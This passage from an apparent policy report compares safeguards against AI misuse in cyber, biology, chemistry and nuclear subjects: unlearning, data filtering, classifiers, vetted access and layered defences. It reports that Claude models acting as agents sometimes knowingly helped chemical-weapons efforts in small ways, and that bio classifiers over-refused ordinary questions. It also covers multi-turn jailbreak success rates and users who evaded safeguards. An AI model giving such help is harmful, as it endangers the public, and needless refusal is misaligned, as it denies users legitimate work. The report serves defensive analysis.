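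#### Doubts about reasoning from basics

One objection is that reasoning from basics is slower and less reliable than remembering. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model has a 95% chance of deducing each one correctly. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole procedure right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a novice could not tell which attempts were wrong. A model can improve the odds by checking its work, but many biological facts, such as what a particular mutation does, can't be deduced and had to be discovered by experiment.

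The objection is plausible, and it supports removal as a way of making misuse harder. But its strength depends on how well a model reasons, which changes from one generation to the next, and on how much of the dangerous knowledge follows from general principles, which is likely to differ between subjects.

Researchers have tested only parts of this dispute. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions about unlearned facts with questions that require several linked steps. For five unlearning methods, including RMU, the multi-step questions recovered more of the facts on most of the models tested, which counts against the idea that indirect routes are always weaker. However, these methods often leave the original fact hidden in the weights, so the models may have retrieved it instead of deducing it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks such as TOFU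 do not check whether a forgotten fact can be reconstructed from related knowledge.

The protein models are a closer test because the filtered versions had not seen the excluded data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting score. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Harmless data therefore restored part of the lost ability but did not replace the viral data.

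This is learning from related examples, which is different from a language model working out how to make a weapon by reasoning. None of these studies took a language model without hazardous knowledge, gave it only harmless material, and measured how often it could derive a real hazardous procedure. The compositional argument and the objection to it therefore remain largely untested for such procedures. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists dual-use knowledge in cybersecurity and CBRN subjects among the main reasons unlearning cannot be a complete safety solution.

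### Where guardrails can act

Developers remove knowledge before a model goes into use. If a user later supplies the missing facts, or the model deduces them, the developer has nothing left to delete except the general abilities that make the model useful. But a classifier that checks the prompt and answer together can still block a dangerous answer, whether the facts came from the model's weights, a pasted paper or a chain of reasoning. Other runtime guardrails can limit what an agent searches for or which programs it runs.

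Shumailov and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning must be accompanied by filtering of prompts and answers. They expect this filtering to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Their argument is a good reason to use guardrails, but it doesn't show that guardrails remove capabilities, since blocking an answer changes neither the model's abilities nor the outside documents it can use.

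Guardrails offer less protection when people fine-tune downloaded models. But if they use a hosted coding agent to do it, the company running the agent has a chance to intervene. Lukosiute met no refusals when fine-tuning Evo 2 with Claude Code in March 2026. Later that year, Claude Fable 5 refused the task when Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include it in their study. Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers extend their safeguards to cover the modification of biological models, but acknowledge that distinguishing harmful coding from legitimate research will take more work.

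## Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear knowledge compared

The four subjects differ in how hard it is to tell harmful work from legitimate research, and in how much useful knowledge a developer loses by removing the dangerous part. Hazardous knowledge is separable if a developer can remove it from a model, or keep it out, without damaging related knowledge. Guardrails instead screen requests as they arrive, usually without reliable information about who sent them or why. The table gives a rough comparison.

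| Subject | Is the hazardous knowledge separable? | Can a guardrail recognise harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Barely, because attackers and defenders use the same skills | Often not from the request alone |
| Biology | Partly: specialist facts are, general research skills are not | Fairly well for known weapons, poorly for new dual-use research |
| Chemistry | Unclear, with fewer tests than in biology | Fairly well for known weapons, with little evidence beyond that |
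| Nuclear | Probably the most separable, because governments keep key details secret | Well in early tests |

### Cybersecurity

A defender has to find a security flaw before repairing it, and often has to show that someone could exploit it. An attacker needs the same skills for those steps. The two differ in what they do next and in whether the system's owner has given permission, but a developer can't sort training documents by either.

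The results for GRAM and RMU suggest that some separation is possible for factual knowledge, though RMU also damaged the model's knowledge of introductory computer security, which defenders need. Both studies used text prediction or multiple-choice questions to measure what a model knows, but the strongest current models can also carry out long attacks by themselves.

#### The Zero Energy test

The clearest public evidence of that ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation, of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in.

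*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model's only instruction was to take administrative control of the part of the network that held research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems.

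| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on all three models, so the two Astra models succeeded where Sol failed because of a difference in capability, not refusals. AISI cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public products, where safeguards are on. Zero Energy therefore shows which capabilities the guardrails restrain, but does not measure how effective the guardrails are.

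The result is also relevant to OpenAI's risk rating. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this ability directly, though only in a simulation.

Zorz reports that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. They drew on cryptography and on detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols, all of which ordinary engineers also study. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. If a model can work out a new attack from general computing knowledge, deleting documents about known attacks would leave much of the capability in place, and removing the general knowledge would ruin the model for programmers.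 Nobody has tested this by filtering the training data of a model this size, but the result makes removal look much less promising for cyber than for biology.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- Automated protection was running on the network's computers, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alarms.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
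- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual for a modern company.

AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could also improve the models' results.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was less alarming. The model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. It averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on tasks that involved avoiding detection, about the same as Sol. Irregular and AISI used different targets,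 so their findings don't necessarily conflict. The weak result on avoiding detection suggests that an active security team, which Zero Energy lacked, could make a considerable difference.

#### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

AI companies often can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, so they increasingly consider who the user is. OpenAI has Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. The blogger Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's programme lets vetted people and organisations use Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1.

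Everyone else gets the stricter version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also now lets its monitoring systems examine more context for accounts it considers higher risk, because a pattern of behaviour may reveal a purpose that no single message does.

Governments can also help decide who gets access. The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the bypass that Amazon researchers found. After it gave approval on 26 June 2026, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. DIGIT reports that the company was still negotiating with officials over access for other partners in the US and abroad.

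Vetting works only while the vetted person controls the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes an Iranian group that developed software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent on the group's other work, much of which looked like ordinary web development.

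Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest cyber safeguards. This may be because strong safeguards push attackers towards weaker models. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and Fable 5 was available for only the last part of the period. The weaker models were also enough to support serious attacks. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude throughout its operations and stole a database of more than 300,000 national identity records.

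#### The open-weight gap

Vetting has no effect on models that people run themselves, so its value depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones. For simpler tasks, there may be no gap. According to DIGIT, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 found during the Amazon researchers' bypass. Restricting Fable 5 therefore did not keep that ability from anyone.

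The gap is probably larger for long, independent attacks. AISI tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so there is no result yet for an open-weight model. If the general lag of several months also holds for this kind of attack, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy in 2027. Vetted access would then have given defenders some months to find and fix flaws using the stronger models.

### Biology

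In biology, a developer can separate more of the dangerous knowledge from the rest. Facts about particular pathogens come mostly from specialist papers, so the *Deep Ignorance* filter could keep much of that knowledge out of the model with little effect on its scores on general benchmarks.

The skills for using those facts are harder to separate. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that cause blood pressure to crash. A model that can't discuss dangerous compounds would be little help in developing medicines like these.

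Anthropic's assessments found that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. The company therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most were harmless. It reasoned that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

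Critics considered the launch safeguards too restrictive. The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, objects that they stopped people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework, and warns against requiring such rules for every future model. The August 2026 update fixed many of these cases. But Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it for their work. It plans to give them access through vetting, as with cybersecurity.

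These limits can block even obviously legitimate users. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

#### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report provides rare evidence of how biology safeguards perform outside tests. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support either medicine or weapons. They reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer its service, some of them through resellers. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it does not name the institutions or countries.

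| Research | What the safeguards did | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | Blocked every exchange about a grant application | Later, editing of related research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study planning |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
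| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Largely did not block it | Help in building both |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Largely did not block it | Research help and progress reports |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked as intended, and the block led Anthropic to investigate and uncover a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists linked to civilian or military institutions. But blocking the requests did not stop the research, because a guardrail on one company's model can't restrict a capability that another company's model also has. The platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator also regained access to Claude within days of being banned.

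Guardrails had a more modest success in the bird flu case. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, neither of which can do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained much less than a stronger model would have provided. The classifiers would have achieved little if Anthropic had kept a more capable model available without them.

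The other three cases are harder to judge. The orthopoxvirus project aimed to weaken the virus by deleting a gene, a common step in vaccine research, so the classifier did not block it. But the findings could also help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against immunity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan, using skills that any biologist needs. Filtering virology papers out of its training data would not have removed its ability to plan an experiment.

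Anthropic says the classifier let the venom and toxin work through "by design". The classifier is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and these users were trained scientists studying new molecules. For research like this, the company concludes that "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because the classifier can't reliably identify what the user intends.

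Anthropic eventually banned the accounts in all five cases. In the venom and toxin cases, its stated reason was that the users were in an unsupported region, so it never had to decide whether the biology was dangerous. Monitoring identified these projects only after Claude had helped with them.

The five cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. A separate search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The number of projects that Anthropic missed is unknown. Anthropic recommends combining classifiers with vetted access and some retention of user data. Vetting and retained data would give Anthropic information about the user that the request does not contain, though keeping more data reduces users' privacy.

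#### Cisco's chatbot tests

Cisco, which sells security products, including some for AI systems, has reported much weaker protection. In July 2026, The Next Web relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The article also gave attack success rates from 8% to 88% across 15 models.

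That range matches an earlier Cisco study, which was not about biology. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, published in May, tested 15 closed models on a broad mix of harmful requests, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. They compared single messages with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. These are some of the success rates:

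| Model | Single message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The study gives good reason to distrust tests that use only single messages. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on those tests, but it failed more than twice as often in conversation. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate from 88% to 43%. Changing a setting is very unlikely to have removed knowledge from the model, so most of that difference must reflect how readily it answers.

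These figures are weak evidence about biological weapons, however. Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may have, including the classifiers that guard biology most closely. They chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The 6,986 attempts in longer conversations came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, so the results are less precise than they would be with 6,986 separate conversations. The researchers also recorded whether the attacker's objective was met, but not whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon.

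The July result is more relevant but harder to interpret, because a chatbot that discusses biological weapons after five turns may be repeating facts from an encyclopaedia. The same article contains better evidence of real danger. Hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

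### Chemistry

Researchers have tested the removal of dangerous knowledge less often in chemistry than in biology. WMDP has far fewer questions on chemistry than on biology or cybersecurity. Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry, and *Deep Ignorance* filtered only biology. Chen and colleagues' filter covered chemical weapons, but their main result combines chemical weapons with the other CBRN subjects. OpenAI's risk ratings also treat biological and chemical risk as one category, so a "High" rating does not show how much a model knows about chemistry alone.

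The limited evidence suggests that hazardous chemistry knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary chemistry knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Many hazardous substances also have everyday uses, and a chemist needs to understand a toxic reaction to avoid causing one.

Toxins show the problem most clearly. Companies usually cover them with biology safeguards because living things make them, but toxins resemble chemical weapons in that they do not spread from person to person. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines and muscle spasms. The CIA once stockpiled saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for suicide and assassination, and scientists use it to study nerve signals. The venom and toxin projects in Anthropic's report are therefore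 also some of the best public evidence on how guardrails handle dual-use chemistry, and the classifier mostly allowed the work.

Guardrails have worked better on known chemical weapons, where Sharma and colleagues' classifiers stopped most jailbreak attempts. But Dombrowski and colleagues found that refusals only hid the models' knowledge of chemistry, as they did in biology.

Refusals can also weaken when a model acts as an agent. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operating a computer, the models sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways". This finding concerns the models' willingness to help, and small amounts of help may not involve any specialist chemistry. But it suggests that a model's refusals in ordinary conversation don't reliably predict how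 it will act when it has tools.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons differ from the other three subjects because governments have kept much of the crucial knowledge secret since the 1940s. A model trained on public text can't have memorised a design that nobody published, so secrecy has to that extent filtered the training data. A would-be bomb maker also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very difficult to obtain.

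Not all nuclear knowledge is secret. Nuclear physics is in ordinary textbooks because power stations, hospitals and universities need it, and governments have declassified some of the history of weapons programmes. A model might piece together more than any one document contains, as Shumailov and colleagues argue about knowledge in general. GRAM's nuclear physics module could separate that subject from others in small models, but a company that removed the whole subject would lose mostly useful knowledge.

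The same secrecy makes it hard to find out what a model knows. A company's engineers usually lack the security clearance to learn which details are sensitive, so they can't write a complete list for a filter to delete. They also can't tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. Government experts can, but publicly confirming a correct answer would reveal the secret. WMDP leaves out nuclear weapons, and independent researchers have no comparable test to check a developer's claim to have removed the knowledge.

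In 2025, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. They developed a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA provided a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see, so the company could build the classifier without access to nuclear secrets. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

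That figure is promising, and the subject probably helps. Few people outside governments have a legitimate reason to ask how to design a bomb, whereas thousands of security professionals look for software flaws every day. A developer can therefore block questions about bomb design without inconveniencing many users. But preliminary tests can't establish how a classifier will perform against determined attackers, or how much nuclear knowledge the model's weights contain. Only people with clearance could fully assess that knowledge, and they would have to keep much of what they found secret.

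## Competing views on layered defences

No single safeguard described so far stops every kind of attacker in any of the four subjects. Many researchers therefore recommend using several at once. Others think that one approach could provide most of the protection, or that the most important safeguards are outside the model, the company or AI altogether.

### Defence in depth

Safety engineers call the use of several overlapping safeguards defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, but several safeguards together block most failures if their gaps are in different places.

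Siddiqui and colleagues apply layered defence to AI with three layers: the training data, the training of the model, and the running system. Filters on training data miss some documents. Further training can reverse refusal training and unlearning. Guardrails on the running system do nothing if a user runs the weights without them. Since the weaknesses differ, one layer can work where another fails. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the strongest defence for open-weight models, and system guardrails the best defence against a model that assembles a harmful answer from harmless facts.

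Some system controls can also give a firm guarantee, whereas classifiers and trained refusals work only with some probability. Information-flow control, for example, attaches a label such as "untrusted" to each piece of information an agent reads, and to anything the agent produces from it. The system can then block a bank transfer that depends on an untrusted web page, even if the model proposes it. The guarantee depends on accurate labels, and working out which inputs influenced an answer can take more computation than producing the answer. The method is also better suited to controlling actions than to restricting knowledge, since no such label marks a virology answer as safe or dangerous.

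*A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) proposes a similar combination for AI used in science: cleaned training data, preference training, runtime guardrails and automated red-teaming. It cites benchmarks and audits in which each layer was insufficient by itself.

### Filtering and Circuit Breaking together

O'Brien and colleagues added Circuit Breaking to their filtered models to test the two methods together. Filtering lasts through harmless fine-tuning but does not stop a model from using a document in its prompt. Circuit Breaking interferes with the use of such documents, but harmless fine-tuning quickly disables it.

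Combining filtering with Circuit Breaking worked better than using either method alone. The combined models resisted a type of prompt-based attack against which filtering alone had been weaker than Circuit Breaking. They also resisted attacks on their activations better, and they often got biology questions wrong even when given the answer. Against fine-tuning, the combination was at most slightly better than filtering alone.

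However, no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied document, probably because only Circuit Breaking protects against supplied documents and fine-tuning removes it. Only one of the model's two safeguards therefore applies to this attack. Adding layers helps most when several of them protect against the same attack.

Both safeguards were inside the weights, so the results don't show how much a classifier on the running system would have added.

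### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that two checks each miss 1% of harmful attempts. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 1% of attempts and their failures are independent, an attempt that beats the first check is no more likely than any other to beat the second. The share that gets past both is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. But if the second check misses half of what the first one misses, the share is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is 50 times as many attempts.

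| Out of 10,000 harmful attempts | Missed by the first check | Of those, also missed by the second | Share that gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Second check misses half of what the first misses | 100 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Both checks miss the same attempts | 100 | 100 | 1% |

In every row, each check misses 1% when tested alone. A developer who tests the checks separately can't tell which row applies, and may believe the second check cut the risk a hundredfold when it only halved it.

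The difference grows if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% in the first row and 39% in the second. These figures only illustrate the scale, because real attackers learn from failures and can reuse whatever worked, so their attempts are not independent.

Safeguards fail on the same inputs when they share a weakness. Two classifiers trained on the same artificial examples may both miss a topic that the examples left out. Safeguards built differently should have fewer failures in common. In Anthropic's tests, the linear probe and the large classifier made partly different mistakes, which is why combining them helped.

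### Whether alignment is enough

On one view, a model that reliably acted on good values would decline to help build a weapon, so separate limits on its capabilities would be redundant. Siddiqui and colleagues call this view "Alignment Sufficiency" and trace it to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that alignment depends on context, because a request can be appropriate in a classroom and illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit applies whatever the context, so it can still work when alignment fails.

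This describes current models well. In the Tech Against Terrorism tests, models complied far more often when users claimed to be researchers than when they declared a harmful purpose. Even a perfectly aligned model could be fooled, though a defender of alignment might disagree, because good values can't supply missing facts. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may send the same words, and the model would not know which of them it was answering. The reply therefore succeeds, but the model's lack of information is the stronger reason for it.

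Siddiqui and colleagues also argue that relying only on alignment training would damage a model's performance more than spreading the burden over several layers. They suspect that most of the damage people blame on alignment comes from limiting capabilities, and point to over-refusal as a sign of this. This part of their case is weaker because they present it as a conjecture and acknowledge that developers mix the two kinds of training so thoroughly that it is hard to tell which one causes the damage. Other layers also have drawbacks. For example, the launch classifiers on Claude Fable 5 did not change the model's weights, but they blocked most biology questions.

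### Whether removal is futile

The opposite objection is that limiting capabilities is a good aim but removing them is impossible. On this view, knowledge in a large model is so spread out and interconnected that nobody can cut out the dangerous part without harming general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues call this the "Futility of Removal". They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but reply that making a capability harder to recover still reduces the threat from most realistic attackers, who have limited resources.

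The strong training-data filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced one measure of hazardous biology knowledge to the level of guessing and hardly changed general test scores. At least for specialist facts in a model of that size, the hazardous knowledge was not too entangled with useful knowledge to leave out. The objection about entanglement is much stronger in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skills.

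The reply that layered defences make attacks take more effort is convincing for hosted models, where each attacker has to overcome the safeguards separately. It is less convincing for open weights, because one capable person can restore the knowledge and publish the result for everyone else. Protection then depends on how hard the knowledge is to restore for the most capable person willing to share it, not for the average attacker.

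### Verifying the user

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes keeping the capability in the model and checking who is asking for it. Wybitul argues that classifiers have the same limitation as refusals trained through alignment, because both have to infer a user's purpose from what the user writes. Many of the individual questions in a harmful project are also ones that students and researchers ask every day, so wherever the provider draws the line, it will refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers.

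The proposed system would work as follows:

1. The provider defines risk categories and publishes what verification each one requires.
2. A classifier checks whether the model's answer falls into a risk category.
3. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the required verification.

Wybitul suggests starting with two levels of access. Users would need no verification for everyday questions and general programming. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, they would have to prove their affiliation with an institution through a work email address and confirmation from an authorised representative. Outside companies that already verify identities would check this proof.

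If an answer clearly fell into a high-risk category, an unverified user would get a refusal that explained which verification was missing. In borderline cases, the model would continue, with extra logging and a later review. Verified users would get answers without interruption, though the system would keep records for audits. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

Wybitul proposes using small expert modules inside the model as the classifier, trained in much the same way as GRAM's. When a question activated the virology module, the activation would trigger the check on the user. A separate monitor may be less capable than the main model and fail to interpret its output. A module that supplies the knowledge should avoid this problem, since the model could not use the knowledge without activating the module. Wybitul presents this design as theoretical, and nobody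 has yet shown that it works in a large language model.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends a similar approach for specialised software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). A tool that predicts how easily a new virus spreads can guide vaccine development, but someone could also use it to design a more harmful variant. NTI argues that managed access makes misuse less likely and lets overseers see how people use the tools.

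The main difficulty is that credentials show who a person is, or claims to be, but reveal little about intent. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users in Anthropic's five biology cases hid which countries they were in. Some were trained scientists who might have passed an affiliation check, depending on which institutions the checker recognised. Someone with a stolen account can also use another person's credentials.

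A supporter can reply that verification is useful even if it doesn't identify intent perfectly. It narrows access from anyone in the world to people whose institutions can be held responsible, and its records help investigators afterwards. That is an improvement over judging the text alone, but "solve" in Wybitul's title is too strong. Wybitul acknowledges problems with privacy, unequal access and false alarms, and adds that companies may need to coordinate because users inconvenienced by the extra checks could otherwise choose a provider without them.

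### Placing the judgement outside the company

Under Wybitul's proposal, the AI company could still decide what counts as dangerous. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026), a philosophy-of-science preprint, argues that this arrangement is not governance. Sawaf argues that a company can't govern a system that it builds, operates and profits from, however good its engineering, just as a football team can't referee its own match. Other industries already separate these roles. US law has barred companies from auditing themselves, and drug makers do not approve their own drugs.

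Sawaf proposes a separate judgement layer between the AI system and its users. Every prompt would pass through it before reaching the model, and every answer or action before taking effect. In this report's terms, the layer is a runtime governor that the AI company does not control. An outside body would produce, host and maintain it, public authorities would write its rules, and other parties could inspect its decisions. Unlike an annual audit, it would work at the speed of the AI system.

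Sawaf argues that self-evaluation is reliable only if the evaluator's failures are statistically independent of the system's failures. A model judging its own behaviour does not meet this condition, because the evaluator and the system being evaluated "are the same system". If the model changes for the worse, its judgement may change with it.

This is a good reason not to rely on a model to check itself, but it applies less well to a company's other safeguards. Constitutional Classifiers are separate from the Claude models they guard and may make different mistakes. An outside body could train its classifier on examples similar to the company's and miss the same attacks. Separate ownership protects against a company weakening its safeguards for commercial reasons, but it does not by itself make two classifiers fail independently.

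Sawaf also considers the objection that only people inside the company can see enough of the model to oversee it, and replies that an outside layer could be designed to have deep access too. Outside oversight and deep access are therefore compatible in principle, but Sawaf leaves the technical design for achieving both to a later paper. A layer that saw only prompts and answers would have no more information about a user's purpose than the classifiers companies already use.

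### What each view assumes about the weights

These positions partly concern different situations, so they can seem to conflict more directly than they do. The table shows each position's assumptions about who controls the weights.

| View | Assumption | What changes if anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | None, but the number of working layers depends on who has the weights | Only safeguards in the training data and the weights remain |
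| Alignment is enough | Nobody hostile can train the model further | Users can train the refusals away |
| Removal is futile | If the knowledge must stay, someone has to control access to it | The knowledge is released with the model |
| Access control | The provider handles every request | Nobody checks the user |
| External judgement | Every request passes through a channel that the outside body can monitor | A private copy of the model has no such channel |

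Publishing a model's weights can make every safeguard on the running system fail at once. Three independent checks that each miss 1% of attempts would together miss one in a million. But someone with a private copy of the weights can switch off all three, so the calculation no longer applies.

Sawaf holds that a governance framework must work against every type of threat, from harm to a single user to an AI system acting on its own, and that success against one type cannot make up for failure against another. The proposed judgement layer does not appear to meet this standard for downloaded models.

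### Open-weight scepticism and safeguards outside AI

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. These sceptical researchers work on the problem themselves, and they include the two lead researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*. They also mention an ineffective attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the success of filtering may depend on details of the method.

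*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* similarly warns against relying too much on current methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because people who run a model themselves may have much easier ways to get around its safeguards.

Falling costs make the problem harder, because a released safeguard stays the same while computing and training methods improve. If undoing a safeguard costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, then after t years it costs

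C / fᵗ

Suppose a developer wants a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 to undo three years after release. If costs halve every year, undoing it must cost $80,000 at release. If they fall to a quarter every year, it must cost $640,000. These rates are only illustrations, but both figures are far above the cost of the longest fine-tuning test that the *Deep Ignorance* filter withstood, which used roughly $200 or less of computing. No attacker would pay more to undo a safeguard than to train a comparable model from scratch, so the cost of training sets an upper limit, which falls as training gets cheaper.

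The calculation covers only computing, and suitable training data may stay expensive. Delay can also be valuable if defenders use the time. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, with limited access first, so that a developer can watch for problems before publishing the weights. OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

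The sceptics' arguments make safeguards outside AI more important. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model still needs materials, equipment and skill to make it. In August 2026, the policy research organisation RAND published a report proposing nine layers of defence against AI-assisted biological attacks. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, groups their aims as managing access to sensitive information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. The report treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent too, because an attack is less attractive if a country can contain it quickly.

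ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), an October summary of the RAND report, explains why the report calls for so many layers. The report considers six types of attacker, from individuals or small groups with few resources to states with AI and biological research close to that of the US. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but would mostly not stop a state, which is easier to deter. Removing knowledge from a model or guarding the model well therefore helps most against attackers with the fewest resources.

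The RAND report covers only attacks at least ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic, and concentrates on preventing them. The hardest of the nine measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the US acted alone. In the opinion article *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026), the report's lead author, urges governments to build these defences before AI's ability to help make weapons for such attacks becomes undeniable.

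DNA-synthesis screening is one of the best-known outside safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and can refuse orders that match. This works whichever AI model the customer used, including one with no safeguards.

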